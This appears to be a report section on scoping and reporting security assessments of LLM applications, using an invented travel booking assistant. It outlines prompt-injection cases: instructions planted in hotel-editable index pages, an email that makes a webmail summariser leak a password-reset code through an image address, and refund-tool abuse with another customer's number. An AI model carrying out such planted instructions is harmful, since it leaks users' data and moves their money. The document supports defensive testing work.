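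Web testers spent most of their effort on permissions. When the client hadn't documented what each type of user was allowed to do, the testers worked out approximate rules by trying requests and drawing on experience. In tests of industrial systems, testers often ran out of time to decode an undocumented protocol and had to give up.

Missing information can also narrow the test before it starts. If the travel company doesn't mention that partner hotels can edit pages in its index, the testing firm won't plan or price tests for instructions planted in those pages. devansh blames inadequate scopes, rather than bad testers, for many AI assessments that miss such attacks.

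Testers who don't know what an application does with the model's output tend to use generic attacks. Capitella's *Spikee* describes an attack tailored to the application, a demonstration webmail product that summarises a user's inbox. The inbox contains a password-reset code. The attacker sends an email telling the model to add an image to its summary, with the code hidden in the image's web address. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends the code to the attacker.

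Capitella built 60 versions of this email, and 19 of them worked. A generic list of attacks might use the same tricks to make the model insult the user, which would reveal little about whether the reset code could leak. Capitella, whose firm sells these assessments, calls running thousands of generic attacks costly, slow and inefficient. CSET similarly says that testing tools are built around particular threats and can mislead testers who are worried about different ones.

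An outsider could have designed the webmail attack after using the product for a few minutes. The booking assistant is harder for an outsider to test because its chat window doesn't show that hotels can edit the pages it reads.

If testers can't find the cause of a failure, the client may fix only the example in the report. Suppose a message claiming to come from "the refunds desk" gets a stranger's booking refunded, and the company's engineers add that phrase to the input filter. A customer who writes "the payments team" may still get the refund. SpecterOps' *Jailbreaker* (2026), which introduces a testing tool, describes how a team changes a prompt or guardrail and the model seems to improve, but then a slightly different prompt causes the same failure. Ordinary software has the same problem. In an example from Atredis Partners, a tester finds one place where an attacker can make a server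 fetch an address the attacker chooses, while ten similar flaws elsewhere in the code go unreported.

Finally, the client may mistake a lack of findings for safety. Synopsys' *Myth 3 penetration testing solves everything* compares a set of stock black-box tests to a "badness-ometer", which can show that a program is bad but not that it is good. Casper and colleagues warn that weak audits can lead the public and regulators to trust a system without good reason. At the travel company, a director might read "no critical findings" and approve a higher refund limit without knowing that nobody tested the hotel pages.

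### Ten days on the booking assistant

Suppose the travel company hires one tester for ten working days. All the day counts here are invented.

| Work | Days without disclosure | Days with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the client's material and questioning its engineers | 0 | 1.5 |
| Working out or confirming the tools, data sources and filters | 4 | 0.5 |
| General attacks through the chat window | 3 | 2 |
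| Attacks on the refund tool and other tools | 1 | 2 |
| Planting instructions in hotel pages | 0 | 1.5 |
| Tracing causes and reach | 0.5 | 1 |
| Writing the report | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** |

Without disclosure, the tester discovers the three tools but not the hotels' editing rights. In the day spent on tools, the tester can make 100 attempts to refund a booking from a second test account. The refund flaw described earlier appears about once in 200 tries, so the tester would probably miss it. If it does appear, half a day is probably too short to find the cause from outside.

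If the client discloses the code, the tester reads the refund handler on the second day and confirms the flaw by calling the handler directly. The tester then has time to discover that the telephone assistant uses the same handler, and to test whether a hotel's page can trigger an email containing a customer's details.

The client also needs an engineer for perhaps three days to collect the material and prepare a staging copy. The company could instead put that effort into three more days of black-box testing. At 100 attempts a day, the tester would then make 400 refund attempts and have about an 87 per cent chance of seeing the flaw at least once. But the cause would still be unclear, and the hotel pages would remain untested.

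Four days of reconstruction is plausible for an ordinary penetration test. *VulnBot* (2025), a paper on automated penetration testing, cites estimates of about ten days for a whole test, with four to six often spent on reconnaissance. An AI agent might do that work in hours, which would remove much of the delay, but it would still struggle to find out who can edit a hotel's page through a chat window alone.

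### How much of this anyone has measured

The claim that withholding material makes assessments shallow rests mostly on testers' experience. Happe and Cito's interviewees overwhelmingly recommended moving from black-box towards white-box testing, because it saves time and money and can cover more of the system. The study is better evidence than a testing firm's sales article because the researchers had no tests to sell, although their interviewees did. It recorded the interviewees' opinions and did not compare their results at different access levels.

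Two pieces of official guidance also favour giving testers more access, though neither provides data. Drummond (2021), in a checklist for payment-card security tests, says that white-box and grey-box assessments tend to be more accurate and comprehensive, while black-box assessments may need more time and money. Jisc recommends white-box testing as the best value because clients pay for testers' time.

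Atredis Partners makes the much stronger claim that whenever a client shares its code, the firm finds bugs that other teams had missed for years. The firm profits if clients believe this, and it gives no counts. Those clients had also hired a new team, so access to the code wasn't the only thing that changed.

The comparative studies described earlier support parts of the argument. The warning about clean results is better supported because it follows from the arithmetic of failed attempts. But nobody has measured how often clients misread clean results, or how often the same failure returns after a fix made without knowing its cause.

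### What black-box testing does well

A black-box test shows what an outsider can achieve against the product that customers use. Bureau Veritas' *Black / Gray / Crystal Boxes* describes the test more narrowly, as showing what an average attacker with limited time and resources could do. That is still useful, and SANS notes that developers can't dismiss the findings as theoretical, because the tester has already exploited the flaws.

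Testing the finished product also catches mistakes that aren't in the code. According to Synopsys, configuration and environment problems are the best results a penetration test can produce. A reviewer reading the booking assistant's code could easily miss that someone had switched off the live guardrail. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that black-box tests don't depend on a system's internal design, so the travel company could rerun the same chat tests after its vendor replaces the model.

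Testers who start without documents are also less likely to adopt the developers' assumptions. If the travel company's diagram shows that only staff can edit the policy index, a tester who trusts it may never check. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025), which sets rules for simulated attacks on financial institutions, strongly encourages the use of outside testers, partly for the similar reason that internal teams have grown used to their own systems.

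Black-box testing can also show whether the client notices an attack. This requires keeping the test secret from the client's defenders, but the client doesn't have to withhold information from the testers. Under the ECB's rules, the defenders know nothing about the exercise until it ends, but the institution may give the testers inside information.

However, searching for information creates activity that defenders could detect. *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, by mnemonic, a firm that carries out these exercises, describes a case in which the firm's testers needed the addresses of a target system. The testers tried to find the addresses themselves before accepting them from the client, so that the defenders had a fair chance to notice the search.

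Some clients buy both kinds of test. Adobe's *Outsourced penetration testing* describes hiring outside firms for both black-box tests with user accounts and white-box tests with access to source code.

### The realism argument

Clients who want a realistic attack often overlook that a real attacker, who may start with no inside information, has no fixed deadline. The ECB notes that attackers may have months to prepare and are not bound by a tester's legal or ethical limits. Its exercises include at least 12 weeks of active testing, far longer than most companies buy, and it still allows the institution being tested to help the testers with information about people, processes and systems. That help should not include switching off security controls or handing over the target.

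mnemonic estimates that an advanced attacker has between six months and two years, compared with four to six weeks for testers working on one scenario. In one exercise, its testers spent weeks looking for a way into a few internet-facing servers and found nothing. The client then told them some file paths, which didn't help either. Finally, the client installed a small remote-control program on a server for them, as a successful attacker might have done, and the testers completed the rest of the scenario from there. If they had insisted on a purely outside attack, the client would have learned little about its internal defences.

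Time can make a large difference to whether an outsider finds a flaw. Suppose an outsider has a 2 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw each working day. A tester with ten days has about an 18 per cent chance of finding it, while an attacker with 130 days, or roughly six months, has about a 93 per cent chance. The rate is invented, and real attackers don't make such steady progress. Giving the tester the code can make up for some of the missing time.

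Some attackers also have inside knowledge. A former employee of the travel company may remember how refunds work, a contractor may have kept a copy of the code, and a stranger may find a leaked system prompt online. A test in which the tester starts with no knowledge of the system leaves these attackers out.

The realism argument still has some force for a company worried mainly about casual fraud. Few people would spend six months trying to get one free flight, and even ten days may be more than a typical fraudster would spend. But anyone can use the booking assistant. If a thousand people each try for half an hour, they spend 500 hours in total, while a ten-day test takes about 80, and anyone who succeeds can share the method.

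### Weak testers and generic tools

A client can share everything and still get a shallow assessment. Atredis Partners admits that many penetration testers can't read source code. If they are given it, they may just run a code scanner and pass on a long list of minor warnings.

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, published in February 2026, aims to help buyers tell real adversarial testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises the guide's warning signs. Weak vendors present stock jailbreak collections as their own work, promise one-click testing or complete coverage, and check only what the model writes, without testing tool calls.

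Access to the booking assistant's code would do little to help a vendor with that last fault. The vendor might report that the assistant can be made to write something offensive, but never test whether it can be made to move money. Better vendors, according to the same summary, test conversations over several messages, produce new findings through custom tests, and have a person verify serious results. The criteria also favour measures such as the rate of unsafe tool calls over scores that the vendor can't explain.

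The guide also addresses the fear of leaks by telling buyers to expect specific answers about how long a vendor keeps their data, who can see it, and whether it goes to another company's model. The last question is important if the testers plan to have an AI agent read the client's code.

usd's *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), a review by a German testing firm, finds the guide useful but too focused on automated tools. usd sells manual testing, so it has an interest in this criticism. It also objects to the guide's division of products into simple and advanced, since a seemingly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions through internal systems.

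usd's most important objection is that the guide concentrates on AI red teaming and neglects the websites, servers and permissions around the model. A vendor could test the model thoroughly and still miss a flaw like the error page that gave Rehme and colleagues an administrator's password.

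## Agreeing access at scoping and reporting its limits

Clients and testers can avoid many of these problems during scoping, when they agree before testing starts on what will be tested, how, and with what access. They should begin with the question the client wants answered. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to settle their purpose first, because it shapes every later decision. The guidance covers model testing and excludes red teaming, but this advice applies equally well to an attack on an application.

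### From the question to the access

To find out whether an outsider can get into the live booking assistant this week, testers need access to its website, an ordinary account and written permission to attack.

Answering "Is any customer's data reachable by another?" takes much more access, because testers have to list every route to customer data and check each one. For that they need the tool handlers, the search function's permission filter and the cache settings. If travel agencies use the assistant for their own clients, testers should also have accounts for two users in each of two agencies, since the software may keep agencies apart but let colleagues see each other's clients. *H1 LLM Application Pentest*, HackerOne's description of its own testing service, calls such isolation tests essential where several organisations share infrastructure.

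| Client's question | Material that matters most |
|---|---|
| Can an outsider get in this week? | Live product, ordinary account |
| Is any customer's data reachable by another? | Handlers, index permissions, cache settings, accounts in two organisations |
| Has anyone already used the refund flaw? | Past traces with tool arguments and signed-in users |
| Can we safely raise the refund limit? | Refund handler, approval settings, payment caps |
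| Would we notice an attack? | Live product, alert records, defenders who don't know about the test |

Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) reports that most clients first say they need to satisfy someone's request for a test report. Schellman, an assessment firm, suggests asking instead what the worst outcome would be if someone exploited the AI feature. devansh also recommends that the scope document define what counts as a pass. For the travel company, the worst outcome might be an attacker cancelling other customers' trips in bulk, and a pass might require every route to the payment service to check who has signed in. Testers can't confirm that from a chat window, so a company that sets this standard has to share its code.

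A client can also buy the wrong test by describing its product too loosely. HackerOne sells a smaller package for chat features within existing applications and a larger one for systems that take actions. The booking assistant could be mistaken for a chat feature, but the smaller package's listed objectives leave out excessive agency (giving a model more power than its task needs), which covers the refund tool, and weaknesses in vector search, which cover the hotel pages. Mentioning at scoping that the assistant issues refunds would show that it meets HackerOne's criteria for the larger package.

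### What to request, and in what form

The list below starts with the material that is most useful for the least effort. This order is a judgement, since nobody has measured it. The code should come from the deployed commit, the saved version that customers are using.

| | Material | Form to request | How testers confirm that it matches production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test accounts | Two users in each of two agencies, two ordinary customers, one member of staff | Compare permissions with those of real accounts |
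| 2 | System prompt and guardrail settings | Exact text and values, with version numbers | Compare with a trace and the settings on the live system |
| 3 | Tool schemas | The definitions the software sends to the model, not a summary | Compare with the same live trace |
| 4 | Architecture diagram | One dated page showing each part, its owner and who can write to it, plus an hour with an engineer | Look for parts that appear in traces but not on the page |
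| 5 | Traces | Full content for the test accounts, with sampling off | Send marked requests and find them |
| 6 | Code | Read-only access to the handlers and orchestration code at the deployed commit | Compare the commit and hash with the live version |
| 7 | Staging copy | Production versions and settings, with a way to call handlers directly | Send 50 harmless requests to both systems and compare the tool calls |
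| 8 | Index access | The application's own search function, usable as different customers, and a list of sources and permissions | Run the same searches on both systems and compare the passages |
| 9 | Evaluation record | Original outputs as well as scores | Check which versions the client tested |

The client can usually supply the first four items in a few hours. Code takes longer to approve, and a good staging copy may take days to build, though a client that already has one should offer it early. The order can also depend on what the testers want to find out. For example, to learn whether anyone has used the refund flaw, they should ask for past traces first.

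The sixth item has become more valuable because reading code is now cheaper. *What an LLM Can Find* (Paganini, 2026) describes an AI-assisted review of GlobaLeaks, an open-source whistleblowing platform that had been through six professional audits. The review found 29 confirmed vulnerabilities for about $3,140 in model fees. This weakens the argument that reading everything costs too much, but it doesn't measure the benefit of access, because the earlier auditors could have read the same public code.

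HackerOne's published scoping list covers user roles, agents, retrieval, guardrails, the model and rate limits, but not source code, the system prompt or traces, so clients may have to volunteer these.

Even willing clients struggle to give testers full access. The AI Verify Foundation (2025), a Singapore non-profit, ran a pilot in which outside firms tested 17 real applications, mostly for accuracy. In five cases, confidentiality, privacy or security limits made it harder to obtain test data, system prompts and sometimes access to the application itself. In four cases the testers lacked detailed traces. One firm, Advai, refined its attacks on a fact-checking service because it knew how each step of the workflow handed over to the next, but the foundation doesn't say how much this improved the attacks.

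To make the comparison with production easier, the client can run a short script on the live system that prints the commit, the model version, the guardrail settings, and hashes of the prompt and tool schemas. It should do this at the start and end of the assessment. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during a 20-day pre-release evaluation, and an application updated daily can change much sooner. If the two outputs differ, testers should repeat their most important attacks on the newer version.

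Testers also need to know whether the client has left anything out. Brundage and colleagues suggest randomly sampling logs to guard against selective disclosure by AI developers. The travel company's testers could pick 30 past requests at random and ask only for the names of the components each one used, which would reveal no customer data. If an undocumented tool handles a tenth of all requests, the sample has about a 96 per cent chance of including it. The sample would almost certainly miss a tool that handles one request in a thousand.

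### Testing in stages

The client can combine an outsider's test and an informed one in the same assessment. Testers can start with a short black-box phase, then receive the internal material, and finally return to the running product to confirm what they inferred from that material.

IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, recommends a similar order in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). Testers first treat the application as a black box and judge its output, then examine its components. The second step is useful even when the output looks right, because an assistant may give the correct answer after retrieving irrelevant documents, and the faulty search could cause an error on the next question.

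In a ten-day assessment of the booking assistant, the tester might spend two days testing from outside, five working with the internal material, one and a half testing the running product again, and the rest writing the report. The parties should agree in advance on the date when the tester will receive the internal material. If the tester has to find a way in first, failed attempts will use up time needed for reviewing the code.

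The outside phase measures how much an uninformed person can discover, and how quickly. It can also show whether the client's staff notice the search. It has to come first because human testers can't forget what they have read.

Before the client shares its material, the tester should write down which tools and data sources the assistant seems to have, which attacks failed, and the likely reasons. The tester can then check those guesses against the material. If the tester found all three tools but missed the hotel pages, the client learns what an outside test of that length would have missed. This is only one tester's result, and another might have found the pages in an hour. Two days without a successful attack are also weak evidence that the assistant is safe.

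After disclosure, the tester uses the new material to explain the earlier failures, then looks for flaws they had no reason to suspect from the chat window, such as the refund handler trusting a customer number supplied by the model.

A suspected flaw may be harmless because something outside the shared code blocks it. For instance, the payment firm might reject a second refund for the same ticket, even though the travel company's handler would send it. The tester therefore tests each serious suspected flaw through the product's normal interface with the protections on.

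The success rate in this last phase is that of an informed attacker. The tester should report it separately from the first phase's result, because an average of the two would describe neither kind of attacker.

### Narrower forms of access

A client with a good reason to withhold something can often share it in a more limited form.

| Client's concern | Narrower form of access | What it still hides |
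|---|---|---|
| The prompt contains commercial know-how | A prompt with passages blacked out, each gap labelled with its subject and length | Rules inside the gaps, and conflicts with the visible rules |
| A copy of the code could leak | Reading on the client's machines | Patterns that the testers' own tools would have found |
| The testers also work for competitors | A clean room and a separate clean team | Details that the attack team would have known how to use |
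| Traces contain personal data | Artificial customers in a copy of the system | Unusual old records, outdated permissions and past attacks |
| The documents are missing or out of date | A developer who answers questions | Whatever the developer has forgotten or never knew |
| A supplier forbids disclosure | A yes-or-no statement from the supplier | How the supplier reached its answer |

Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries for reading on the client's machines, such as supervised document rooms and accounts that expire automatically. Brundage and colleagues also mention monitored laptops that the client issues to auditors. The testers may see every line of code this way, but they read more slowly without their usual tools. If the client also bans AI tools from the room, it loses much of the saving from the recent fall in the cost of code review. It could instead install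 an agreed AI tool for reading the code on its own machines.

Companies considering a merger use clean rooms, which are isolated physical or digital spaces, to examine each other's confidential information. The people allowed to see the material form a clean team, and they take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. For the booking assistant, two reviewers could read the refund code in a clean room and give the attack team only a list of calls to try, including one with another customer's number. The attack team could then confirm the flaw without seeing the code. If a call failed in an unexpected way, the team would have to go back to the reviewers, which would take time.

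Artificial data works well for testing permissions, since an invented customer's booking needs the same protection as a real one. But it can't show whether an attacker has already used a flaw. To check that, the company can search its real refund logs for mismatched customer numbers and give the testers only the count.

A developer's answers are quick to get but easy to misread. "We check ownership" could mean a check on the booking, the account or the customer number. The tester should ask the developer to open the handler on a shared screen and point to the line that does the check.

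Yes-or-no statements give the least information. Charnock and colleagues cite an example in which OpenAI told METR, an outside evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement could alert an evaluator to a conflict, but it doesn't show how thorough the internal tests were.

The parties should agree in writing what the testers may keep and when they must delete it. Brundage and colleagues also want a fast way to settle disputes over access, with independent mediation. A three-day argument about one file would use up nearly a third of a ten-day test, so the client should name someone who can settle such disputes the same day.

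### What a model provider can and can't supply

A client that rents its model can ask the provider for documentation, the exact model version, notice of changes and the terms for storing customers' text. The client may also be able to get logs of its own requests and details of any filter it can adjust.

In Europe, clients of some providers have stronger grounds for asking. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers that have signed the European Union's code must give companies that build on their models the necessary documentation and clarifications within 14 days, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay. A reply could therefore arrive after a ten-day assessment has ended, so the travel company should send its questions before testing starts.

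Even with documentation, testers can't inspect the model's weights or training process, as devansh points out, and they often can't see the provider's filters or the model's full reasoning. They can still measure how the model behaves inside the application, but if an attack succeeds, they may not be able to tell whether the provider's filter missed it or never examined it.

The provider's security work doesn't cover the client's software. Under Schellman's 2024 guidance, the provider has to protect its own servers and network, while the client has to protect its access keys, handle the model's output safely and monitor usage. The refund handler is the client's responsibility, so the provider's test report isn't evidence that it is secure.

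The travel company also can't authorise attacks on systems it doesn't own. It should ask the provider which tests its terms allow and what request limits apply. One refund request leads to four model calls, so 400 attempts could need 1,600 calls. The testers should use a separate account with the provider so that a suspension for suspicious activity doesn't take the live assistant offline.

### Writing the limits into the assessment report

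OWASP advises testers to set minimum coverage before they start, including which layers they will test, how deeply and with how many attacks. They should then report any gaps in that coverage as findings. For retrieval, an untested route into the index is therefore a finding, and the client shouldn't assume the route is safe.

A client may reasonably object that coverage findings pad the report with problems nobody has shown to exist, and testers could use missing access to excuse poor work. Coverage findings should therefore have their own heading, apart from confirmed vulnerabilities. Each should name the untested part, explain whether the cause was a refusal, a shortage of time or a technical obstacle, and state what it would take to finish the work.

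Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when an AI company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite ISA 705, an international standard under which financial auditors who can't get enough evidence about something important qualify their opinion or decline to give one. The same restraint suits an application assessment. If the travel company withholds its email handler, the tester has no grounds for calling the handler insecure, but shouldn't report that customer data is safe either.

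Testers should also report how much work went into the test. In *Anatomy of a Report*, Trail of Bits puts the number of person-weeks on the cover so that readers can judge how much weight the findings deserve. *IS penetration tests and IS web checks*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI), describes such tests as showing the vulnerabilities that testers can find at that time, with reasonable effort and the agreed methods.

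Readers outside the company may see only a summary. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators disclose enough for readers to assess an evaluation's quality and limits. If the travel company sends its business customers a summary that says "no critical findings", the coverage statement should go with it. The company may correct factual errors in a draft and remove secrets, but it shouldn't be able to delete the reported gaps.

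Here is a short statement for the booking assistant, with invented details.

| | Statement |
|---|---|
| Effort | One tester worked for ten days, from 2 to 13 November 2026. |
| Version | The tester examined prompt version 31, code commit 7c1e9d and the model version listed in the appendix. The company fixed the refund handler during the test, in commit a04b52. |
| Access received | The company provided the live website, seven test accounts, three tool schemas, the orchestration code, the lookup and refund handlers, and a staging copy with full traces. It removed two passages about sales from the prompt. |
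| Access refused | The company withheld the email handler, which belongs to a contractor, and customers' traces, which contain personal data. |
| Parts not reached | The tester did not examine the telephone assistant, conversations in languages other than English, or the program that reads partner hotels' PDF files. |
| Trials | Before the fix, 2 of 400 chat attempts on the staging copy refunded another customer's booking. After the fix, none of 400 did, and the handler rejected all 40 direct calls with a false customer number. |
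| Supported conclusion | The fixed handler checks the booking against the signed-in user, so a false customer number no longer produces a refund. |
| Unsupported conclusions | The evidence does not show that all customer data is safe from other customers, or whether anyone used the refund flaw before the fix. |
| Coverage finding | Partner hotels can add PDF files to the index, and the tester had no time to try a hostile file. Testing this route would take one more day and a hotel account. |
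| Conditions | These conclusions apply to the versions above. The company should retest after it changes the model, adds a tool or lets new people write to the index. |

The row on trials includes the direct calls because 400 failed chat attempts alone would be weak evidence that the fix worked.
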